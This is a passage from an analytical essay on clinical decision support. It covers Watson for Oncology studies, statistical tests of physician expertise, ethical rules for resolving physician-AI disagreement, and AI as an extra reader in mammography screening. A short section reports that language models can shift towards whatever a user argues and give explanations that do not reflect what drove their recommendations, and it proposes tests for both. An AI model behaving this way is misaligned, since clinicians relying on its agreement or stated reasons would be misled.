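Physicians can also learn from the machine. The usual evidence is *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues. Between 2016 and 2018, the tumour board at Manipal's cancer centre in Bangalore decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer. The board then saw Watson's recommendations, with the supporting evidence, and could revise its decisions.

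The board changed 136 decisions (13.6%). In 55% of these, it said Watson had provided recent evidence for a newer treatment, and in 30% it said Watson had offered an alternative better suited to the patient. In the other 15%, the reason was new insight from the patient's genetic and clinical data or from evolving clinical experience.

Software could plausibly keep up with new drugs better than a busy tumor board. But in Shanghai, early versions of Watson still listed irinotecan as a treatment after surgery when the Chinese and American guidelines no longer recommended it outside trials.

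The abstract's numbers are hard to reconcile. It reports that Watson and the board agreed in 92% of cases, which leaves about 80 disagreements, yet the board changed 136 decisions. Somashekhar and colleagues may have measured agreement after the board revised its decisions. If not, at least 56 of the changes were in cases that already counted as agreement, perhaps because the board moved from a treatment "for consideration" to a "recommended" one, and those changes would be less impressive. The 92% also looks wrong, since the rates given for the four cancers average about 90%.

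Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they don't report what happened to the patients, so the changes may have been improvements or mistakes.

The study's independence from IBM is also open to question. The abstract lists Sepúlveda as retired from IBM Research and gives the source of funding only as "Other". In the conference's disclosures, Somashekhar and colleagues all declare no relevant relationships. An oncologist writing on IBM's blog described working closely with Manipal's doctors on an earlier comparison of Watson with their board. Several of the same researchers wrote *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), which a university catalogue labels an industry collaboration. IBM had a product to sell and was close to this line of research, though none of this shows that the 13.6% is false.

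IBM staff also publicised the result. *The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2019), written by a senior physician at IBM Watson Health, cites the 13.6% as evidence for "an AI solution" without naming Watson. It also calls the study retrospective, although the study's title describes it as prospective.

### Testing whether overrides carry information

Aikemu and colleagues found that patients survived longer when the team's decision matched Watson's recommendation. More than half of these patients were still alive at the end of follow-up, while median survival among the others was 29 months. The team may have seen that some patients were too ill for the treatment Watson recommended. It may also have harmed patients by departing from good advice. Or the patients may have been older and sicker in ways already recorded in the information given to Watson, which Aikemu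 and colleagues think probably played a large part.

A fair test would compare patients who look identical to the machine. If the physician's judgement still predicts which of them will do badly, the physician must be using something the machine isn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Call the information available to the machine *X*, the patient's outcome *Y*, and the physician's prediction *Ŷ*. The hypothesis that the physician adds nothing is

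*Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*

which reads "*Y* is independent of *Ŷ*, given *X*". Once we know *X*, in other words, learning what the physician thought tells us nothing more about the outcome.

The test pairs patients who have the same *X* and randomly swaps the physician's two predictions within each pair, many times. If the physician adds nothing beyond *X*, the shuffled predictions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real ones fit much better, the physician probably does add something.

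Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. For *X*, they used the nine facts that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how dangerous such bleeding is. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days of being sent home.

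Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians seemed replaceable by a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

A test compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts. In 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need the hospital. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs. Coin flips would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. The test can't identify what the physicians had noticed, but Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score leaves them out, and a physician can ask about them.

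Extra information does not necessarily improve a decision. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) divided the same patients into seven groups that simple prediction rules could not usefully divide further. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions to the algorithm's predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be chance.

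One of the policies tested consulted the physician about a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with the physicians' 77%, but it would have caught only 97.4% of those who did, below the guideline minimum of 99%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary admissions must be avoided to justify missing one patient who needed admission.

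Clinicians can add information even when they see only what the algorithm sees. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) examined 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung. In 148 of them, nearly 30%, all eight predicted a collapsed lung. Three radiologists rejected 43%, 48% and 19% of the false alarms in this group, but also 16%, 27% and 7% of the real cases. The radiologists had only the same X-rays, so they must have read some of them better. A better algorithm could learn to do the same, but no algorithm can learn about a blood thinner that isn't in its data. The scoring may also have favored the radiologists, because the correct answer was the majority opinion of five other radiologists.

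Alur and colleagues also consider how to design a model for physicians who will override it. If a physician always ignores the model for patients over 65, only its accuracy on younger patients matters to her. They prove that one model can be nearly the best available for many such physicians at once, provided that each decides when to override it by simple rules based on recorded facts. The proof doesn't cover overrides based on facts missing from the record.

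These three papers apply the method to bleeding, chest X-rays and photographs of people who had attempted an escape room, but not to cancer. Cancer treatment would be a harder test, because the physician's decision changes the outcome. If an oncologist withholds chemotherapy from a frail patient who then dies, the oncologist may have predicted the death correctly or helped to cause it. Alur and colleagues say that their test doesn't deal with this problem. The problem was smaller in the emergency study because a different specialist chose the treatment after admission.

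Oncologists could avoid most of the difficulty by testing diagnoses, since a pathologist's opinion doesn't change what the tumour is. For treatment, each oncologist could write down a prognosis before the decision. Researchers could then compare only patients who received the same treatment and whom the machine couldn't distinguish.

### Fifteen facts or four

The case for relying on the clinician depends on her using what she knows. Chen and Gale's breast cancer example suggests that she uses only part of it, since about 15 facts were wanted and three or four were used.

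*Delphi-panel analysis of appropriateness of high-dose chemotherapy* (2000) examined a single decision, whether to give high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own blood-forming cells. Nine breast cancer experts rated how appropriate this treatment was in 2,058 hypothetical situations, created by combining clinical variables in every possible way. The study then used recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits the cases by whichever variable best separates high ratings from low ones.

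A few variables were enough to describe the panel's ratings. If the cancer had not spread to distant organs, the panel considered the treatment appropriate for women with ten or more affected lymph nodes, uncertain for those with four to nine, and inappropriate for those with three or fewer. If it had spread, the ratings depended on where and on how it had responded to chemotherapy.

In *Data integration in legal evaluations*, Faust (1989) reviewed studies of clinicians who believed that they combined most or all of the data about a person. He concluded that this belief was largely an illusion, that more data did not necessarily make clinicians more accurate, and that simple formulas could usually reproduce their judgements.

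This is good evidence that clinicians overestimate how many facts they weigh, but much weaker evidence about how well they spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that should override a prediction. The hypothetical patients had only the characteristics the researchers gave them, so the experts had no chance to notice anything unusual. The analysis also used the panel's median rating, which would not reflect a fact that mattered to only one or two of the nine. And relying on four facts may be reasonable if those four contain most of the useful information.

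A physician who normally looks at four facts could miss a fifth when it matters, especially if it is in a six-year-old letter from another hospital. Software can read old letters without fatigue, which suggests that it should search the record for anything that might change the decision, while the clinician looks for relevant information that was never recorded.

### Reading the whole record

Watson could use only what someone had entered in its fields. A language model can read the clinic letters and nurses' notes, where frailty, past side effects and a patient's doubts about treatment are most likely to appear. In principle, access to these notes should remove many of the reasons clinicians had for overriding Watson.

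The studies of language models and tumour boards described earlier mostly don't test this, because the researchers gave the models a summary in which someone had already decided which facts were relevant. The Split study from 2026 came closer by using the board's case documents, and the answer that recommended nivolumab despite a known aneurysm suggests that a model can be given a fact that should change its recommendation and still not take it into account.

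Models also sometimes flag what physicians miss, as ChatGPT-4 did with the liver transplant patient in the Red Journal cases. Single cases like these can't show how often models catch or miss important details. To measure how much reading the whole record helps, researchers would have to give the same model full records for a random subset of patients and summaries for the rest, then have specialists check which important facts it missed.

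Some facts are never written down, so longer records would not supply them. Alur and colleagues note that a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may take blood thinners without any record of it. Patients' preferences can also change after they were last recorded.

Reading the notes also makes the model less independent of the physicians who wrote them. If an oncologist writes that a patient is too frail for chemotherapy and the model then advises against it, the model may only be repeating her opinion. When two physicians disagree, the model's recommendation may match the view of whichever one wrote more in the record. A hospital could reduce this problem by removing the physicians' recommendations from the notes before the model reads them, but a word such as "frail" is both a fact about the patient and a judgement about treatment.

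The test for human information needs one change to work with a model of this kind, because no two patients have identical records. Even with only nine facts about each patient, the 2,893 patients in the bleeding study formed 669 groups, most of them tiny. Researchers can instead group patients by the model's prediction and check whether, within each group, the oncologist's prognosis separates those who do well from those who do badly. If the prognosis separates them less clearly when the model has read the full record than when it has read a summary, the full record contains some of what only the oncologist knew.

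## Rules for when physician and machine disagree

When an oncologist and a program recommend different treatments for the same patient, the oncologist can overrule the program, follow whichever of the two is more accurate, or ask another physician. Ethicists have discussed each option as a general rule. A hypothetical case with invented numbers makes them easier to compare.

A 68-year-old violin maker has had a colon cancer removed. Without chemotherapy, 30 in 100 patients like her relapse within five years. One drug lowers that to 22 and adding a second lowers it to 18, but the second drug leaves 15 in 100 with lasting numbness in their fingers. Her oncologist recommends one drug and the hospital's software recommends two. The software has her scans, pathology report and age, but nobody has entered her occupation.

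### Why contradiction should bring in another physician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) gives the full argument for the rule of disagreement. It starts from the idea that a second opinion is the judgement of an equal. The second physician has the same evidence as the first and takes the same care, so both opinions deserve the same weight. Philosophers call a disagreement between two such people a peer disagreement. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that each physician should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. The physician in charge may still reject the second opinion, but must be able to justify doing so.

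Equals settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. If a colleague also preferred two drugs for the violin maker, the oncologist could ask him why. He might mention a recent trial, and she might reply that numb fingers would end the patient's career. One of them might persuade the other, or they might agree that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel consider this ability to give reasons a large part of expertise. A good track record can't replace it, because having been right about most patients doesn't explain why a recommendation is right for this patient.

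Kempt and Nagel argue that a machine can't take part in such an exchange. Its output comes from statistical associations in its training data, and nothing the oncologist says will change it. Some tools estimate which features of a case affected the output most, which comes close to giving reasons. But they think the oncologist still does the reasoning, since she has to use her own medical knowledge to work out why those features might matter. She could also adjust the program's settings until its recommendation looked sensible to her, but then it would no longer be an independent check on her opinion.

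A physician shouldn't dismiss an accurate system without a justification, but she can't question the system to find one. So if the machine's diagnosis contradicts hers, the contradiction "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the machine confirms her diagnosis with high enough confidence, she doesn't need to do anything more.

Kempt and Nagel compare the machine to a colleague with a record of precise diagnoses who disagrees with the physician in charge and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They say the physician shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

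Under the rule of disagreement, a physician who disagrees with the machine consults a second physician. This reverses the proposal to consult the machine when two physicians disagree. The two physicians discuss the case, and the one in charge still decides. In Berger and colleagues' procedure, the second human is also consulted last, but that person's independent judgement decides the case.

The order of consultation could change the violin maker's treatment. Suppose a second oncologist also favours two drugs. If the hospital consults the software last, the count becomes two to one in favour of two drugs, and the decision looks settled. If the hospital consults the second oncologist last, the first can tell him about the violins, and he may change his mind.

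Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnosis, and only for systems that produce a complete diagnosis of their own, so it has to be adapted to cover chemotherapy. Treatments can differ by degrees, and the rule doesn't define how large a difference counts as a contradiction. Their introduction suggests some tolerance, since it permits the machine's opinion unless that opinion deviates "too far" from the physician's. A hospital would have to decide whether a dose 10% lower than the oncologist's is different enough to call a colleague.

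### Whether agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that a machine's agreement with a physician doesn't necessarily confirm her diagnosis, because the two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. A physician who can't see how the machine reached its answer can't tell whether it confirms hers. They accept that this matters less for fairly simple tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer from its appearance. But they conclude that a rule requiring a second physician when physician and machine disagree would, if applied consistently, also require one when they agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than without AI, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

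They are right that agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean agreements need as much checking as disagreements. In the earlier example, where the physician and the machine are each right 80% of the time, the physician is wrong in half of the disagreements but in only about 6% of the agreements (4 / 68). A second physician's time is therefore much more useful on a disagreement.

But that 6% is an average. In the version with easy and hard cases, about 22% of the agreements on hard cases are wrong if those cases are as hard for the machine as for the physician. A hospital could require a second physician whenever the machine's recommendation differs from the first physician's, and also when the two agree on a type of case known to be difficult. This takes much less work than checking every agreement and answers much of the objection.

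Agreement is much weaker evidence if the physician sees the machine's answer before forming her own. If she adopts it half the time, the effect is the same as when one physician gives way to another. A second physician would be called half as often, and three times as many shared errors would get through. Kempt and Nagel anticipate that physicians might work backwards from the machine's diagnosis, and suggest either software that responds only after the physician has given hers or an appeal to professional ethics. The software seems safer, because many experienced radiologists repeated the planted errors in the mammography experiment.

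### Whether physicians really exchange reasons

Another commentary in the same journal questions whether physicians who request second opinions really exchange reasons. Some evidence supports this doubt. The Dutch specialists in Jahanzeb's review kept quiet about minor differences, and the simulations with pathologists settled disagreements by counting readings. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) tells physicians to consider a consultant's advice seriously, and says a follow-up discussion may be warranted if the advice doesn't seem appropriate. An ordinary second opinion can therefore be a letter that the physician in charge reads and either follows or ignores.

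Kempt and Nagel could reply that they describe how physicians ought to settle disagreements, and that a physician who doubts a consultant's letter can at least telephone its author. That is a real difference between a consultant and a machine, but it is smaller than they suggest, and it has no effect when the physician doesn't call.

Whether the rule adds work or saves it depends on what the hospital did before. In the 80% example, the rule requires a second physician for 32 patients in every 100. A hospital that used to get a second physician's opinion on every patient would need 68 fewer of these opinions, while one where a single oncologist normally decides alone would need 32 more. If each took 225 minutes, as second opinions did at the German cancer centre, the 32 extra opinions would add 120 hours of work per 100 patients. A quick conversation with a colleague would take much less time,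 but it might not be as careful as Kempt and Nagel expect a second opinion to be.

Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule gives up some of the time AI could save and does little for places short of specialists. They would drop it in places without doctors if software became good enough for laypeople to use, because getting some diagnosis would matter more there than a clear division of responsibility. They don't discuss small hospitals with one oncologist, who would have no colleague to ask when the AI disagrees.

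### Language models that answer objections

Kempt and Nagel published their argument about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The premise that a machine gives no reasons that anyone can challenge now looks dated, at least for language models, which can produce reasons for a recommendation, respond to an objection and change the recommendation. The violin maker's oncologist could type in her patient's occupation and receive a revised answer within seconds.

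A revised answer isn't necessarily a better one. In the Red Journal cases, ChatGPT-4's recommendations improved after it had processed the experts' opinions, but they also contained fewer new points. The model may have picked up good arguments from the experts, or it may just have moved towards whatever they had written. If an oncologist can talk the model into any recommendation she likes, its agreement isn't evidence that she is right. A colleague could check for this by arguing the opposite side in a separate session. If the model agrees with both of them, neither should count its agreement as support.

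A model's stated reasons also may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. The model generates its explanation as more text, which needn't describe the calculation behind the recommendation. The explanation might cite the tumour's stage when the recommendation depended on the patient's age. The tumour board studies described earlier mainly compared recommendations, so they provide little evidence about this. Researchers could test it by changing only the age in the record and running the model again. If the recommendation changes but the explanation didn't include age, the stated reasons were incomplete at best.

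Human experts might also do poorly on such a test, since they tend to overestimate how many facts they weigh, yet we still expect physicians to give each other reasons. For the decision at hand, the oncologist mostly needs reasons she can check. When a model cited two trials in support of temozolomide, anyone who looked them up could see that they didn't support it, without knowing why the model had cited them. Reasons protect an oncologist much less when she has no time to check them, and fluent ones could then do more harm than a recommendation given without reasons.

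Responsibility is a separate matter. Suppose the colleague who died had left a detailed letter explaining his diagnosis. The physician in charge could check each step, find it convincing and adopt the diagnosis as her own. This seems acceptable, even though the colleague can no longer answer for it. A language model that gives checkable reasons is much like the letter. Kempt and Nagel could reply that the physician would then bear the responsibility alone, whereas a living colleague would share it. That is a good argument for having a second physician when the stakes are high, but it no longer depends on machines being unable to give reasons.

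### Following whichever is more accurate

Under a rival rule, the physician should defer to the machine if it is more reliable than the physician. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) attribute versions of this rule to two pairs of philosophers.

Bjerring and Busch argue that a physician who takes seriously her duty to get the facts right will align her verdict with a superior AI system's. But they think this would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its answer, the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give it. But they write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", since the algorithm's developers probably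 trained it on the opinions of several experts.

The strongest argument for deference is arithmetical. In a simple example, two physicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the machine's accuracy is the variable. The example assumes that all three make errors independently and that the second physician's view settles any disagreement between the first physician and the machine.

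| Machine's accuracy | Always follow the machine | Always overrule it | Ask a second physician when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 86.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 94.4% |
| 98% | 98% | 80% | 95.4% |

Even when a machine is right 90% of the time, much more often than either physician, asking a second physician gives better results than always following the machine. Above about 94%, following the machine is better. That threshold falls to about 91% if the two physicians share errors as they do in the example with easy and hard cases, because the second physician then adds less. So when a colleague is available, deferring to the machine makes sense only if it is far more accurate than the physicians.

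The investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone could come to outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Two of the three have an obvious commercial interest in this being true, but Agarwal and colleagues also advised against having radiologists and AI read most X-rays together. Physicians have an interest of their own, and in a survey EMARKETER also reports, 99% of them wanted to keep final authority over recommendations made with AI.

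Those who favor deferring to the machine can also point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because the drugs have worked in practice. Kempt and Nagel reply that following a machine because it is usually right settles what to do but leaves the disagreement unresolved. I doubt many patients would care about the distinction if the machine was right more often in cases like theirs.

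The more serious problem is that accuracy has no clear meaning for many treatment decisions. If the physician defers to the machine, the violin maker gets two drugs. For every 100 patients, the added drug prevents 4 relapses and causes 15 cases of lasting numbness, so it is worth taking only if she considers numb fingers less than about 27% as bad as a relapse (4 / 15). A record of past accuracy can't show how she weighs the two. Bjerring and Busch allow that a physician's practical know-how may excuse her for departing from the machine's advice, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that calling this an excuse still makes following the machine the normal duty.

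### Letting the physician overrule the machine

Official guidance mostly favours the physician. The EU's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance, for example, both call for a human to be able to override the system. But a physician who can override a recommendation still has to decide when to do so. Pozzi and colleagues cite an international guideline on healthcare AI under which humans should overrule predictions "when necessary", but which doesn't explain when that is. Overruling the machine in every disagreement would not be sensible, because the physician would then gain nothing from the software, as the table's column for that rule shows.

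There is a good case for selective overrides. They are quick, they leave one identifiable person responsible for the decision, and that person may know something important that the software doesn't, as the emergency physicians in Alur and colleagues' study evidently did. The violin maker's oncologist also knows something the software doesn't. If the oncologist overrules it, the violin maker gets one drug and keeps full use of her fingers.

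Physicians can also overrule a machine that is right. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people suffered serious injuries after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that there is little documentation of comparable accidents with medical AI. Meehl's point about clinicians who see too many exceptions seems a better reason for caution, because it comes from research on clinicians' predictions.

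Physicians may hesitate to overrule the machine even when they should. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and she risks liability if the lump turns out to be cancer. Agreeing with the machine is less work and feels safer, so physicians may often defer to it even under a rule that gives them the last word.

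### An objection to all three rules

Pozzi and colleagues think that all these rules share four mistaken assumptions:

1. Physicians should always resolve a disagreement with a machine.
2. They should resolve it by deciding who has epistemic authority, meaning whose judgement is good enough to follow without weighing the other evidence.
3. Agreement between physician and machine is unproblematic.
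4. A disagreement makes the physician and the machine opponents.

The third assumption overlaps with an earlier criticism by Jongsma and Sand, who also wrote the newer paper. That paper adds the term "false confirmation", from work by Rosenbacke and colleagues, for cases in which a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong. The assumption fits some rules less well than others. For example, someone can defer to a machine because it is more accurate without believing that agreement guarantees a correct answer.

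Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case to show what the rules miss. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Acute lung clots can be deadly if untreated, but very small ones may not need treatment. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which is risky for this patient because of past bleeding in the digestive tract and chronic kidney disease. An imaginary program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs, partly because the patient is worried after earlier bad experiences with blood thinners.

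Deferring to PE-TER would mean setting aside those worries, but overruling it might mean missing a useful warning. Consulting a second physician would take time, and that physician might propose yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker could instead treat PE-TER's output as one more piece of evidence and decide on a short course of blood thinners.

A compromise can be worse than either original plan. A short course still exposes the patient to bleeding, and it may protect less well against further clots than a full one. Pozzi and colleagues give no evidence that it would be the best choice here. Their account of PE-TER is also confusing, because at one point it compares the patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, with others who are stable and generally healthy. If the program made that comparison, it made a mistake, and Dr Parker has no reason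 to compromise. Their worry about delay also applies less to the violin maker, whose chemotherapy would normally start weeks after the operation.

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Physician and machine may be using different evidence, as when Dr Parker can see how the patient looks and PE-TER has only the scan and perhaps the record. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, because there is often no objective standard for how much risk is acceptable. Or the disagreement may be about values. Both recommendations in the example are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against a dangerous clot and Dr Parker's against dangerous bleeding.

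How a physician should respond to a disagreement with the machine depends on its cause. The physician might look for more evidence, repeat a test, adjust a dose, postpone the treatment or refer the patient to another specialist. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could cover all disagreements and that trying to write one would be a mistake.

This is a more realistic picture of medicine than any of the three rules, but it gives a busy physician much less guidance. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the official guidelines for not specifying when to override the machine, but their own proposal doesn't specify it either and leaves detailed criteria to future research. A short essay, Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also leaves open which disagreements physicians need to resolve.

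Better software might help with part of this. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that physicians should treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. They propose systems that display how uncertain a prediction is, flag missing patient data, and prompt physicians to justify their judgements. Jongsma co-wrote this editorial too, so it isn't independent support for the paper. Flagging missing data is probably the easiest proposal to implement. If the software had shown the oncologist that it had no data on her patient's occupation, she would have had an obvious explanation for its recommendation.

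### The same patient under every rule

The four approaches look most different when the reason for the disagreement varies. In the first three rows of the table, the oncologist recommends one drug for the violin maker and the software recommends two. In the last row, both recommend one drug.

| What lies behind the recommendations | Deference | Override | Rule of disagreement | Pozzi and colleagues' approach |
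|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software used an old pathology report that overstates the stage | Two drugs | One drug | One drug, if the second oncologist reads the new report | Correct the record, then decide |
| The oncologist hasn't heard of a new trial that strongly favours two drugs | Two drugs | One drug | Two drugs, if the second oncologist knows the trial | Find the trial, then decide |
| They weigh relapse against numbness differently | Two drugs | One drug | Whatever the oncologist decides after talking to her colleague | Ask the patient |
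| They agree, but both used an old report that understates the stage | One drug | One drug | One drug | No set procedure |

In each of the first three rows, deference follows the machine and override follows the physician, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Override therefore leads to the right treatment and deference to the wrong one when the report is outdated, and the reverse is true when there is a new trial. The rule of disagreement can get both cases right, but only if the second oncologist knows what the first one doesn't. If the dispute is about how to weigh numbness against the risk of relapse, two oncologists could discuss it at length without learning what the patient wants.

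Looking for the source of the disagreement works best in all three of these situations, provided that the oncologist can find it. She will probably spot the old report if the software lists the information it used, but otherwise she may never spot it. A sensible procedure might therefore start with the quickest checks, in which the oncologist compares the software's information with her own, looks up any evidence it cites and, if the choice depends on the patient's values, asks the patient about them. She would call a colleague only if the disagreement remained. This would keep the safeguard that Kempt and Nagel want while taking less of other specialists' time. The procedure is untested, though, and the three rules have had little testing either. The closest to a test is Berger and colleagues' simulation, which combined existing judgements without any discussion.

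None of this helps in the last row, where the violin maker gets too little treatment and nobody notices. Only the stricter version of the rule, which Jongsma and Sand derive as an objection, would require a second oncologist in that case, and it would also require one for every other patient on whom the oncologist and the software agree.

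## Breast cancer screening: what radiologists do with a machine's dissent

The violin maker's oncologist would have to decide for herself what to do about the software's recommendation. Breast screening programmes already have a fixed procedure for when readers disagree, and several have tried it with an AI as one of the readers. Together they have screened hundreds of thousands of women this way, so we can count how often radiologists acted on the AI's reading when it differed from a radiologist's, and how often they found cancer when they did.

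### Double reading and the consensus discussion

In double reading, two radiologists separately judge each mammogram normal or abnormal. If both call it normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either flags it, the case goes to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes the British version, called arbitration, which some sites also use for women whom both readers want to recall.

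Consensus review mainly removes false alarms. It lowered recall rates without affecting cancer detection in a study led by Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals, as AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports.

An AI can replace one of the two radiologists, or it can act as a third reader whose flagged mammograms also go to discussion. It can also sort mammograms by risk, so that low-risk ones need only one radiologist, or give a warning only when a radiologist calls a suspicious mammogram normal. When an AI's flag alone triggers a discussion, the procedure resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, because a contradiction from the machine brings in more people.

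### ScreenTrustCAD

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested several of these arrangements at once. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI program, Lunit's Insight MMG, each read every mammogram without seeing the other readings. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers. They could now see the AI's score and the area it had marked.

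Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to 4% more cancers being detected and 4% fewer recalls. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls, though radiologists still had to discuss everything it flagged. Lunit paid part of the trial's costs. Since June 2023, the hospital has had one radiologist with AI support assess its screening mammograms (Karolinska Institutet, 2023).

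These totals don't show how radiologists responded when the AI contradicted them. A follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorts the cases by whether radiologists, the AI or both had flagged them.

| Flagged by | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
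| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

(The follow-up covers 590 fewer women than the original paper and 34 fewer cancers. That is a cancer rate of nearly 6%, so the missing women may be those who came to screening with a lump.)

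A woman flagged only by one radiologist was three times as likely to be recalled as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers suggest that radiologists rely less on the AI than on a colleague, so screening programmes may be getting less out of AI than they could.

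### Whether the radiologists distrusted the AI

These figures are consistent with distrust of the AI, but also with radiologists treating every flag alike. Suppose they recall any woman whose chance of cancer looks higher than 3%. Of 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flags, 40 might show something alarming that both readers overlooked, with a 25% chance of cancer, while the other 960 show harmless calcifications. Of 1,000 that only one radiologist flags, 140 might show a vague shadow with a 3.5% chance of cancer, while the rest show little of concern. The radiologists would then recall 4% of the women in the AI's group and 14% in the other, and find cancer in 25% and 3.5% of those recalled, respectively. This is almost exactly the Stockholm pattern.

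The balance of opinion also differed between the two groups. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already called it normal, and Dembrower and colleagues thought in 2023 that knowing this made the radiologists in the discussion less inclined to recall the woman. When only one radiologist had flagged it, the other radiologist and the AI had called it normal. If all three readers count equally, the vote was two to one against recall in both groups, but if only the radiologists count, it was two to none against recall in the first group and one to one in the second.

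Among women with two flags, radiologists recalled a larger share of those flagged by both radiologists than of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although they found nearly seven times as many cancers in the second group. This may be because radiologists tend to agree on what looks suspicious. If two of them flag a shadow, two more will probably see it too, whether or not it is cancer. If so, a consensus discussion is a poor check on errors that radiologists share. The researchers acknowledge, in AuntMinnie's report, that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

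To tell distrust from good judgement, researchers need to know how many of the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the radiologists did not recall turned out to have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues plan to look for these cancers. Until then, the 22% applies only to the women the radiologists recalled.

### The AI's lone flags in two other programmes

Two studies also used an AI as an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, in which an AI called Mia ran alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Radiologists took another look whenever Mia recommended a recall and routine reading had not. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of a program called Transpara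 for 15,356 women in a German screening unit.

| Programme | Flagged by the AI alone | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

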